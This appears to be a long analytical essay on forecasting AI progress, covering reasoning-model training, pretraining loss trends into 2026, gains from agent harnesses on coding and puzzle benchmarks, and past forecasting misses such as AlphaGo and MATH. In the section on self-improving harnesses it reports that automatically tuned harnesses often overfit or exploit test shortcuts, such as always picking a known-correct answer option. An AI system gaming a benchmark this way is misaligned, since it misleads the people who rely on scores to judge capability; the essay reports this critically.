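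Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave base models and their reasoning versions hundreds of attempts at each problem. The base models solved at least as many problems as the reasoning models, which suggests that the abilities were already there. But someone using the base model would still have to find the one correct answer among hundreds. Researchers at Nvidia later trained a model for longer and found that it could do some tasks its base model could not, however many attempts the base model had.

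### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

By the publication test, reasoning models look like engineering integration. The basic learning rule dates from 1992. In 2022, researchers showed that large models do better when they work step by step, and others trained a model on its own worked answers, keeping only those that reached the right result. Programs had long learned games such as Go from wins and losses alone. DeepSeek's recipe used a simple reward and a known type of learning algorithm. It appeared only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, although DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that the approach worked.

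The case for a breakthrough is that nobody before o1 had published gains this large from the same ingredients. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, which gave developers a new way to use compute to improve a model. An expert who knew all the ingredients in 2022 might have expected better arithmetic, but probably not a 15-point gain on the index with no change in the base model.

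OpenAI's o1 seems better described as integration than as a breakthrough, because the principle was old and the surprise was how well it worked at scale. Training on human feedback was similarly hard to classify in 2017. Even if o1 counts as a breakthrough, that accounts for only the first 15.5 of the 22 points. OpenAI gained the other 6.5, from o1 to o3, with a method it already had.

Knowing the idea may not have been enough to benefit from it quickly. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that capability growth roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 but at Anthropic only in late 2025, and suggests that both increases may reflect the same speed-up from reasoning. If so, Anthropic needed about a year to get the full benefit of a method that OpenAI had already demonstrated. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI help with coding.

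### How much progress happens at a fixed loss?

The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 covers one company over a short period. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on recent text and fitted an equation of this form:

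ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c is the yearly rise in scores among models whose base models predict text equally well, and it came to 6.9 points. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) did not require base models that predict text better.

Because release date stands in for post-training, the 52% also includes the effect of anything else that improved over time, such as data copied from stronger models or closer attention to the benchmarks in the index. Ivanov also doubts that the figure necessarily carries over to the leading closed models. Still, the 52% suggests that OpenAI's years of flat loss were an extreme case, and that a forecaster would normally need to track both stages of training.

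Gains from this kind of training can also lead forecasters to expect progress too soon. Developers can apply it most easily to tasks whose answers a program can check, and benchmarks contain many such tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of capability but not on a fourth, which was based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. WeirdML gives models five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Anyone who treats o3's 22-point gain as an equal improvement at all kinds of work will expect too much, and would also need to estimate deployment separately.

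### 2026: the loss starts to fall

OpenAI's curve steepens sharply in early 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it and found that the loss fell by about 0.156 a year after February, 7.1 times as fast as before. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how they draw the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

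Pachocki regards this as the most important kind of progress. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, because predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. A model with a loss of L can store text in L / ln 2 bits per token using a standard coding method. That is 1.30 bits at GPT-4o's loss and 1.10 bits at a loss of 0.76. To save those bits on unfamiliar code, a model has to predict what the programmer will do next, which often requires inferring what the program is for.

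A small change in the average can come from a large change on difficult tokens. Much of any program, such as closing brackets, is easy to predict. If a model were already certain of nine tokens in ten, the whole drop from 0.904 to 0.76 would have to come from the tenth, where the model would give the correct token about four times as much probability as before.

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence for Pachocki's view and against putting integration first. More than a year of reasoning training on base models with nearly the same loss had greatly improved scores, but according to The Rupture Brief, models began solving open problems only once the loss reached about 0.76. A forecaster who had decided in 2025 that pretraining no longer mattered would have had little reason to expect this.

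However, the systems that solved those problems also had reinforcement learning, and nobody has published a test of the same base models without it. Improvements in pretraining and reinforcement learning may multiply, since a better base model solves more problems during reinforcement learning and so has more successes to learn from. The threshold of 0.76 is also known only in hindsight. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

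Even if pretraining matters most, integration could still be the main source of progress. Developers can lower pretraining loss with a new principle, more compute, or a combination of known methods and better data. Pachocki's argument is about the stage of development at which intelligence arises, so the importance of integration still depends on why the loss fell.

### Why did the loss fall faster?

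*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, offers an explanation that needs no new principle. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept buying chips. Once OpenAI fixed the pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use the idle capacity for larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart, by gw's estimate. That is enough time for another of the largest training runs, which outsiders think take three or four months.

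This fits the timing of the bend, though gw calls it the null hypothesis to beat, not an established fact. It also implies that the recent pace comes partly from the one-time release of a backlog. From February 2024 to November 2026, OpenAI's loss falls by an average of about 0.06 a year, well under half the recent rate of 0.156. If so, someone who extrapolates the recent rate will overestimate progress after OpenAI has used up the backlog.

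Larger training runs probably account for part of the fall, but OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would show whether the models improved more than their extra compute would predict. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is a reason to doubt that huge runs explain all of the improvement, at least at Anthropic.

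New methods and better data are hard to separate from compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that many changes to model design mainly make larger runs possible, so a fix that saves little compute in a small experiment could still make a lot of unused capacity usable. This makes gw's account more plausible, and "solving the pretraining problems" could therefore include some real invention.

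AI assistance could have sped up any of this work. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who noted that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error. The loss curve alone cannot show whether AI sped up the work, because faster research and a backlog of old research would both make the curve steeper.

Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat. A backlog of improvements at OpenAI explains that difference well, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. Something the companies shared, such as more compute, better data or AI assistance, probably contributed. None of this evidence identifies a new scientific principle. The most likely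 explanation is a backlog of mostly known improvements combined with larger training runs. AI assistance plausibly contributed too, but by an unknown amount.

### Is the bend real?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. One of his concerns is that OpenAI measured the loss on code, and companies have trained recent models more heavily on code, so the curve would exaggerate the models' general improvement. Anthropic's curve has the same weakness, so it can't resolve this concern. Ivanov's results are more reassuring, because losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other text rose and fell together across the open models, and the choice of text made little difference to the 52%.

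A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens could also distort the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4o used a different tokeniser from GPT-4, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If a model has a total loss of 900 on a file of 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90 per token. If a new tokeniser splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of about 0.95 per token. An uncorrected change could have hidden some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain a fall that began two years later. The code sample was also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, so individual points may be unreliable. These problems make the size of the bend uncertain, but they probably do not account for all of it.

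In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich compared the loss with two broad measures of capability, Epoch AI's index and METR's own, and found that neither sped up when the loss did. Their proposed explanation, as Techkoll summarises it, is that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how effectively they use many tokens together. Benchmarks that let a model write as much as it likes reward both skills.

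Suppose an index rises by 15 points every year. In 2025, 13 of those points might come from better use of tokens and 2 from lower loss. In 2026, the split might be 5 and 10. The loss curve would bend sharply while the index still rose in a straight line. This explanation fits the earlier models well, because o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but used its tokens far better. However, it requires gains from token use to have slowed at about the time gains from lower loss sped up. OpenAI might have caused that by moving researchers and chips back to pretraining. METR's researchers offer their explanation only as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

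The indices could also be missing something. Neither loss nor an index score has a natural unit, so a straight line on one scale may be a curve on the other, and benchmarks that models have nearly mastered leave little room to show a large improvement. The solved mathematics problems might be a sign that the indices are missing something, but they might equally be the result of steady progress crossing a threshold, since a problem is either solved or unsolved.

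If the indices are right, a forecaster who tracked only OpenAI's loss would have expected capabilities to arrive later than they did in 2024 and 2025, and might now expect them too early. Extrapolating the capability index would have been more accurate through both changes, and would not have required a view on whether pretraining or later training was responsible.

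## How much does the software around a model add, and does the gain last?

Changing only the harness, the software around the model, is the most direct test of integration. The model's weights stay the same, so a higher score must come from the harness, any extra computation it uses, or chance.

### One pass through a programming task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports on public software projects. A model can only produce text, so the harness does everything else. It copies the project, as it stood before anyone fixed the bug, into an isolated environment, then sends the model the bug report, instructions and a list of tools.

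The model might output a command that searches the code for a function named in the report. The harness runs the command and returns the result. Later commands open a file, edit it and run the project's tests. If the harness returns error messages from the tests, the model revises its work. This continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. The benchmark then checks the result with tests that the model had no access to.

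The harness normally resends the conversation at every step, so a long task can fill the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the number of bugs solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Current products usually have much larger windows, so this result shows the benefit of good memory management when the window is very small.

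### Compute-equivalent gains in 2023

Davidson and colleagues converted published results, mostly from 2022 and 2023, into compute-equivalent gains. These are four of their examples.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several benchmarks | Up to 10 times as much |
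| Toolformer, a model with a calculator, search and other tools | More than 20 on facts and arithmetic, 1 on translation | About the same |
| LATS, a program that explores and scores many lines of attack | More than 10 on short programming problems | About 80 times as much |

Toolformer is only partly a harness improvement, because its developers also fine-tuned the model to use the tools.

The figure for LATS is a lower bound. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train. A more exact figure requires an assumption about how scores rise with compute. If they rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then:

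gain = r^(H / S)

H is the number of points the harness adds, and S is the number that r times as much training compute would add. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, a simple agent loop scored 32 and LATS scored 71, so H is 39. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with plain prompts, so S is 15, and r is 10. The gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400 times as much training compute.

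Davidson and colleagues called this estimate very uncertain because it rests on two models. If GPT-4's advantage had been 20 points, the gain would have been only about 90. A gain can also look large because extra training compute barely helps on that test, and the inventors of a technique tend to publish results from the benchmarks where it does best. The numbers are good evidence that harnesses mattered in 2023, but they are too uncertain to use in a forecast without adjustment.

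### GPT-4 on SWE-bench

When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, each model received files chosen by a search program and had to write the whole fix in a single response. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, this way. SWE-agent, a harness from Princeton, raised that to 18% in April 2024. It let the model move around the project, showed it about 100 lines of a file at a time, and rejected edits that broke the syntax. By June, another harness, CodeR, had reached 28.3% with the same version of GPT-4.

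That is a tenfold rise in eight months with no change to the model, and none of the parts was new. More than half of the rise came from the basic loop of acting, seeing the result and acting again. Some of the rest was specific to the benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues noted that the best harnesses often had knowledge of the benchmark built in, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing test cases. A forecaster who had measured GPT-4 only in its first harness would have badly underestimated what it could do.

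### Gains on newer models

Software around a model continued to produce large gains in 2025. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in which a model writes a proof, improves it, checks it strictly for errors and corrects them. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes this check several times in a row. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems. The same models earned only 21% to 38% of the marks when researchers took the best of 32 attempts, so making many attempts doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

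On ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, the startup Poetiq had Gemini 3 Pro write a program for each puzzle, run it on the examples and revise it. The score rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. A week later, GPT-5.2 Pro reached about 54% without Poetiq's harness, although OpenAI may run several attempts inside that product. Gains can also fail to carry over to other tasks. On one interactive game in ARC-AGI-3, a purpose-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

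The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton, tests models in standard harnesses. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the leaderboard's own harness. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, raised the score by 36 points, to 78%. It rose another 17 points, to 95%, when the researchers corrected mistakes in the grading.

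The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported in its 2025 trend data that models scored considerably higher on software tasks with good harnesses than with minimal ones.

### The newest comparison on current models

Most of these comparisons used a single run, although a model's answers vary between runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same one. They tested seven models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5, on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark.

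They used three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with tools for editing files and automatic summaries of long conversations. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else. Its instructions and tool descriptions take up about 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code.

Rerunning the 45 hardest tasks typically changed the outcome of 13% of them. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. No harness was consistently the best. On a larger set of 391 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.1% with the minimal harness and 95.1% with Claude Code, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

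Some combinations of model and harness did behave differently. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently in part because it didn't ask the model to continue when a long reply was cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Its results with one model were therefore a poor guide to its results with the other.

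In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) also found no clear average advantage on private tasks, which the models could not have seen in training. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness and in a neutral one. Claude scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's harness on 61 tasks from software projects and 24 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems, so the differences nearly cancel over all 80 tasks.

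The harness can still make a large difference to cost. Liu and Han found that one model cost three to four times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier, more extreme result, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% on a test of command-line work in one harness and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

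Liu and Han measured what extra machinery adds to a basic harness, so these findings do not show that current models can do without one. mini-SWE-agent still runs commands and returns the results, as SWE-agent did for GPT-4. Liu and Han also ran the agents without internet access, and even their larger set of tasks could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 5 points for a single model.

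### Do stronger models need less help?

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared public SWE-bench Verified scores for successive models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an open-source harness called OpenHands scored 13.6 points more than mini-SWE-agent. With Claude 4 Sonnet, its lead was only 5.5 points. Part of the drop occurred because the OpenHands team's earlier result used five attempts at each task, with a trained critic choosing one. With a single attempt, OpenHands scored 60.6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a lead of 7.8 points.

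High scores also leave less room for gains in percentage points. OpenHands' 13.6-point gain cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures by 29%. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's 2-point lead over the minimal harness would also mean 29% fewer failures, if the difference is real. SWE-bench Verified has become too easy to show whether the benefit has disappeared.

On harder tests, the gain from a more elaborate harness also appears to shrink as models improve, though less consistently. Hu and colleagues ran ten open models on SWE-bench Pro, which has more difficult bugs. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. In the DeepSeek family, the lead was small for the weakest model, larger for the intermediate ones and only 0.6 points for the strongest. This may be because weak models can't use an elaborate harness and strong models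 don't need one.

*LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over very long inputs, also found that weaker models tend to gain more from a harness. The best harness raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 0% to 38.5%, but GPT-5.6-sol's only from 60% to 68%. GPT-5.6-sol's scores on some individual tasks changed much more than its average. mini-SWE-agent raised its score on one task from 44% to 100% and lowered it on another from 58% to 42%. Among very small models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much its scores varied between harnesses.

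METR's comparison of specialised and general harnesses is often cited as evidence that elaborate harnesses add little. METR resampled its results many times and counted how often each harness scored higher. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code scored higher than a plain loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex scored higher in 14.5%.

Only the Claude comparison tests a product against a plain loop. For GPT-5, METR compared Codex, a fairly simple loop, with Triframe, METR's own more complicated harness. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give strategic advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR's error bars are wide enough that the test could easily miss a moderate advantage, so the GPT-5 result doesn't show that simple harnesses are as good as complex ones.

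A LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the improvement people noticed in late 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex and did not show up on METR's chart. METR had tested both products, but it acknowledges that agents work alone in its tests, whereas people usually check on these tools as they go. A harness that makes a model easier to supervise could therefore be very useful without raising any of METR's scores.

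Claude Code added 36 points to Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench but nothing on METR's tasks, most likely because the harnesses it was compared with were not equally good. METR's plain loop let the model work freely, while the leaderboard's harness, first built for older models, seems to have limited it. If so, a harness for a strong model mainly needs to avoid limiting what the model can do. That still takes engineering, because somebody has to notice when an old harness has started to lower the model's performance.

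### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a general reason to expect harness gains to fade. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses growing computing power overtakes it. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched deeply beat those that relied on human understanding of the game.

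Much of a harness is human knowledge of this kind. An instruction to reproduce the bug before changing any code is useful until reinforcement learning teaches the model to do this itself. Step-by-step prompting is the clearest case so far. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues credited it with a ninefold gain on several benchmarks, though they found smaller gains with more recent models. Reasoning models now work step by step without being told to, so most of that gain now comes from the weights rather than the harness.

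Sutton's argument applies to only some parts of a harness. By his reasoning, detailed instructions should lose their value sooner than tools, tests and repeated attempts. However much a model is trained, testing whether a program works still requires something to run it on. Sutton named search, along with learning, as a method that keeps improving with more computation, and Huang and Yang's pipeline is partly a search through possible proofs.

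Integration remains important even when models absorb its gains. Companies train models to use tools inside a harness, so the harness helps to produce the next model. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on the records of one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. A test on a finished model measures only what the harness still adds, not what earlier harnesses contributed to its training.

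### New harnesses for stronger models

The main reply to Sutton is that a stronger model can use a harness that would have been useless to a weaker one. Hu and colleagues found some support for this on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch but can run the original to see what it does. On this task, unlike on bug fixing, only the latest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

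Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, using the strongest Qwen model, which scored 42.9 with mini-SWE-agent alone. File tools added 4.6 points. Separate copies of the model for studying the original program, comparing outputs and reviewing the result added 5.9. Compressing the conversation lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later. All the parts together added 7.4 points, less than the sum of the two largest individual gains. Replacing mini-SWE-agent with Claude Code added 9.5.

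In one example of such gains, an agent using the minimal harness ran the original program 133 times, missed much of what the program did, and passed 25% of the tests. With the fuller harness, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. But Hu and colleagues had switched off the models' built-in reasoning and cut the step limit from 1,000 to 300. A model that could think and work for longer might have needed less help from the harness.

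Models can now also improve their own harnesses. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model examines its failures and proposes changes to its harness, and the system keeps a change only if it doesn't reduce performance elsewhere. The score of GLM-5, an open Chinese model, rose from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks across several apps. All nine combinations of model and benchmark also improved on tasks that had not guided the changes. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with a harness built by an AI system outscored the larger GPT-5.4 without a harness on all four benchmarks.

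*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) gives a reason to discount gains like these. It studied 21 cases in which an automatic method had significantly improved a harness on the tasks used to develop it. In 14 of them, more than half of the gain came from overfitting to those tasks or from using more computation per answer. In one set of 35 questions, 21 included the option that a stronger result could be proved, and that option was always correct. A harness can learn to choose it without getting better at mathematics. *Self-Harness* avoids part of this problem by holding the budget fixed and testing on other tasks. But a harness can also gain from a test's structure in ways other than overfitting. The harness in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, for example, did best on a benchmark with an explicit shortcut that it could turn into fixed rules.

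### What each pattern would mean for a forecast

How much harness gains change a forecast depends on whether they last. Suppose models in a plain harness gain 15 points a year on some capability index, and a better harness adds 5 points today. The table shows how long the best complete system would take to reach two milestones under different assumptions about those 5 points.

| Assumption | Milestone 30 points away | Milestone 150 points away |
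|---|---|---|
| No harness gain | 24 months | 120 months |
| One-off step, which later models absorb | 24 months | 120 months |
| Constant head start of 5 points | 20 months | 116 months |
| Separate growth of 5 points a year | 18 months | 90 months |

A one-off step matters only for milestones that are close, and mistaking it for a lasting trend makes forecasts too early. With a constant head start, a forecast based on the plain harness is four months late for any milestone, while with separate growth the error increases the further away the milestone is. The 5 points in that last row build up over the coming years, starting from the plain system's current score.

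On bug fixing, the gain from added software looks most like a short head start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands and five attempts scored 66.4%, slightly more than the 64.9% that Claude 4 Sonnet, released three months later, scored in the minimal harness. The OpenHands team didn't get that result until April 2025, so their lead over the new model was only about a month. Claude 4 Sonnet with OpenHands scored 70.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched that in the minimal harness four months after Claude 4 Sonnet came out. On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq's lead over plain models lasted about a week. These are a few cases from two benchmarks, and some of the plain models may have improved partly because they were trained on similar tasks.

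The threefold yearly gain that Anthropic informally estimates would be separate growth, but the estimate is not for harnesses alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that nearly all the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied date from 2022 and 2023. Many were first attempts at giving models tools or a loop to work in, and developers can take that first step only once.

A direct way to test whether harnesses improve separately from models is to run one model in harnesses from different years. Liu and Han did this on a small scale by running Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks, it scored within one task of its scores in the current release. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain on a fixed model while token use nearly doubled. So for fixing bugs, recent harness development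 has added little that a forecaster would need to count separately from the model. Nobody seems to have run the same test on open-ended work like ProgramBench, where the strongest models still gain from a better harness.

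## Which AI forecasts were too slow, and why?

Tests of different harnesses show what integration adds to a model, but judging whether forecasters allowed for it requires dated forecasts, their outcomes and some idea of why the two differed. The best-documented misses involve games and benchmarks, where outcomes are easy to score.

### AlphaGo

In 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom when a computer would beat a top Go player without a handicap. Coulom had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, and in 2006 he had introduced Monte Carlo tree search, the method that strong programs relied on. He said maybe ten years, and added that he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one in March 2016, about eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed.

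Monte Carlo tree search explores promising sequences of moves and, in its original form, judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so the search needs guidance. In *Nature* in January 2016, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described how their program, AlphaGo, guided it. They trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They improved this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, then used millions more of these games to train another network to estimate who would win from any position. During a match, AlphaGo used the move-predicting network to choose which moves to explore, and judged positions by combining the other network's estimate with the results of quick games.

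All of these parts had precedents. A backgammon program had learned from self-play in the early 1990s, and by 2014 several researchers had trained networks to predict Go moves. Computing power helped, but combining the parts helped more. A version of AlphaGo on one machine with eight graphics chips won 494 of 495 games against other programs. The version with 176 graphics chips beat the smaller one 77% of the time. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2016 that hardware and the size of DeepMind's effort explained much of the jump. He had a point about training, which used 50 graphics chips for about four weeks, more than most Go programmers could afford.

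Silver and colleagues also wrote that people had thought such a victory at least a decade away, so the evidence isn't just one reluctant guess in a magazine. Coulom had invented one of the main parts but still didn't foresee what the whole system would do, much like the engineers at Kasper Instruments who recognised every part of Canon's machine.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

MATH is a benchmark of about 12,000 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in March 2021, the best model solved 6.9%. They calculated that, on the existing trend, a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%. They concluded that the field would probably need "new algorithmic advancements". Accuracy had fallen when they asked the model to write out its steps before answering.

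Jacob Steinhardt, whose group at Berkeley had built the benchmark, paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind that August to predict the best scores over the next four years. Their estimate for 30 June 2022 was 12.7%, according to *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022). *Language models surprised us* reports that they thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3%.

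In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they built Minerva from PaLM, Google's existing general language model, and tested it in three sizes. They trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages, keeping the formulas that earlier data collectors had often thrown away. A prompt with four solved problems led the model to write out its reasoning. They had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer, which works because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right.

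| Weights | PaLM | After technical training | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the technical text added 24.8 points and voting added 16.7. Making PaLM 67 times larger raised its score by only 7.3 points without these two changes, compared with 24.9 points with them.

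Training compute does not explain what the forecasters missed. Minerva's middle-sized model took about 3.3 × 10²³ operations to train, assuming 6 operations per weight per token and including the 780 billion tokens of PaLM's original training. OpenAI had used nearly as many, 3.1 × 10²³, for GPT-3 in 2020. A developer with a budget from before the forecast could therefore have reached about 43% with Minerva's recipe, although voting multiplied the computation per problem by up to 256.

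It is less clear whether forecasters could have known the methods Minerva would combine. When they answered in August 2021, further training on specialised text was standard, and OpenAI had just shown that sampling many programs and filtering them greatly improved coding results. But the papers that established step-by-step prompting and majority voting for language models did not come out until January and March 2022. Every method was known by the time the team assembled Minerva, and Lewkowycz and colleagues called the dataset their main novelty. Step-by-step prompting and majority voting are both simple, and neither looks like a new principle, so Minerva is best described as integration with some small inventions made along the way.

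The resolution date also makes the miss look larger than it was. Google released the result on the day the forecast resolved, and Steinhardt was told this was a coincidence. A day earlier, the best published score on the whole benchmark was still 6.9%, so the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. They expected a score just above 50% in June 2025, so by the fairer measure of delay, their forecast was about three years too late.

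That is still a large error, and better forecasters made it too. Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026. Four years early, Minerva's score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt himself had found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly aggressive. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

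### A forecast made by listing parts

After this failure, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group working out what could improve the score next. According to *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), a better method than majority voting might add 8 points, more technical training about 5, a better-trained base model 4, and improved step-by-step reasoning 3 to 5. He estimated a gain of 21 points if a large company tried, then adjusted for the chance that none would and compared the result with past rates of progress. His final median forecast for June 2023 was 73%, and the actual score was 69.6%.

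He used the same approach for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record with 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the 19 scientific and technical subjects, scoring 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9%. A system as good as the better of the two in each area would score:

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

The Hypermind forecasters' median prediction for the top MMLU score by June 2023 was 72.5%, lower than two existing systems would have scored if combined. This is unusually direct evidence that forecasters underweighted integration, because both systems' results were already published and the combined score was easy to calculate. Steinhardt thought the forecast was too low and predicted 82%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023.

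But GPT-4 reached its scores as a stronger general model, not by combining Chinchilla and Minerva. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt concluded that the gain on MMLU came mainly from scale. On MATH, he had identified most of the factors behind the gain but missed others. He forgot that larger models usually train on more text, and he hadn't considered that the next record-holder might use less mathematical text than Minerva. OpenAI's researchers had also trained the model on its own correct solutions, intending only to tidy up its format, and Steinhardt attributed about 8 points of the gain to this step.

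Steinhardt's method looks promising, but these are only two forecasts, and he made them just after a surprise had led everyone to expect faster progress. The Metaculus community did slightly better overall. Its members may also have listed parts, or they may just have raised their expectations after the same surprise.

### The 2022 tournament and the Mathematical Olympiad

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other kinds of question) made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. The organisers reviewed the first results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

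| Outcome | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate on all four questions, but both groups expected progress to be slower than it was. The four outcomes share causes, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Minerva surprised some forecasters partway through the tournament. In the opening round, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave a 95% probability to a MATH score below 55% in 2024. They raised their forecast sharply in the final round.

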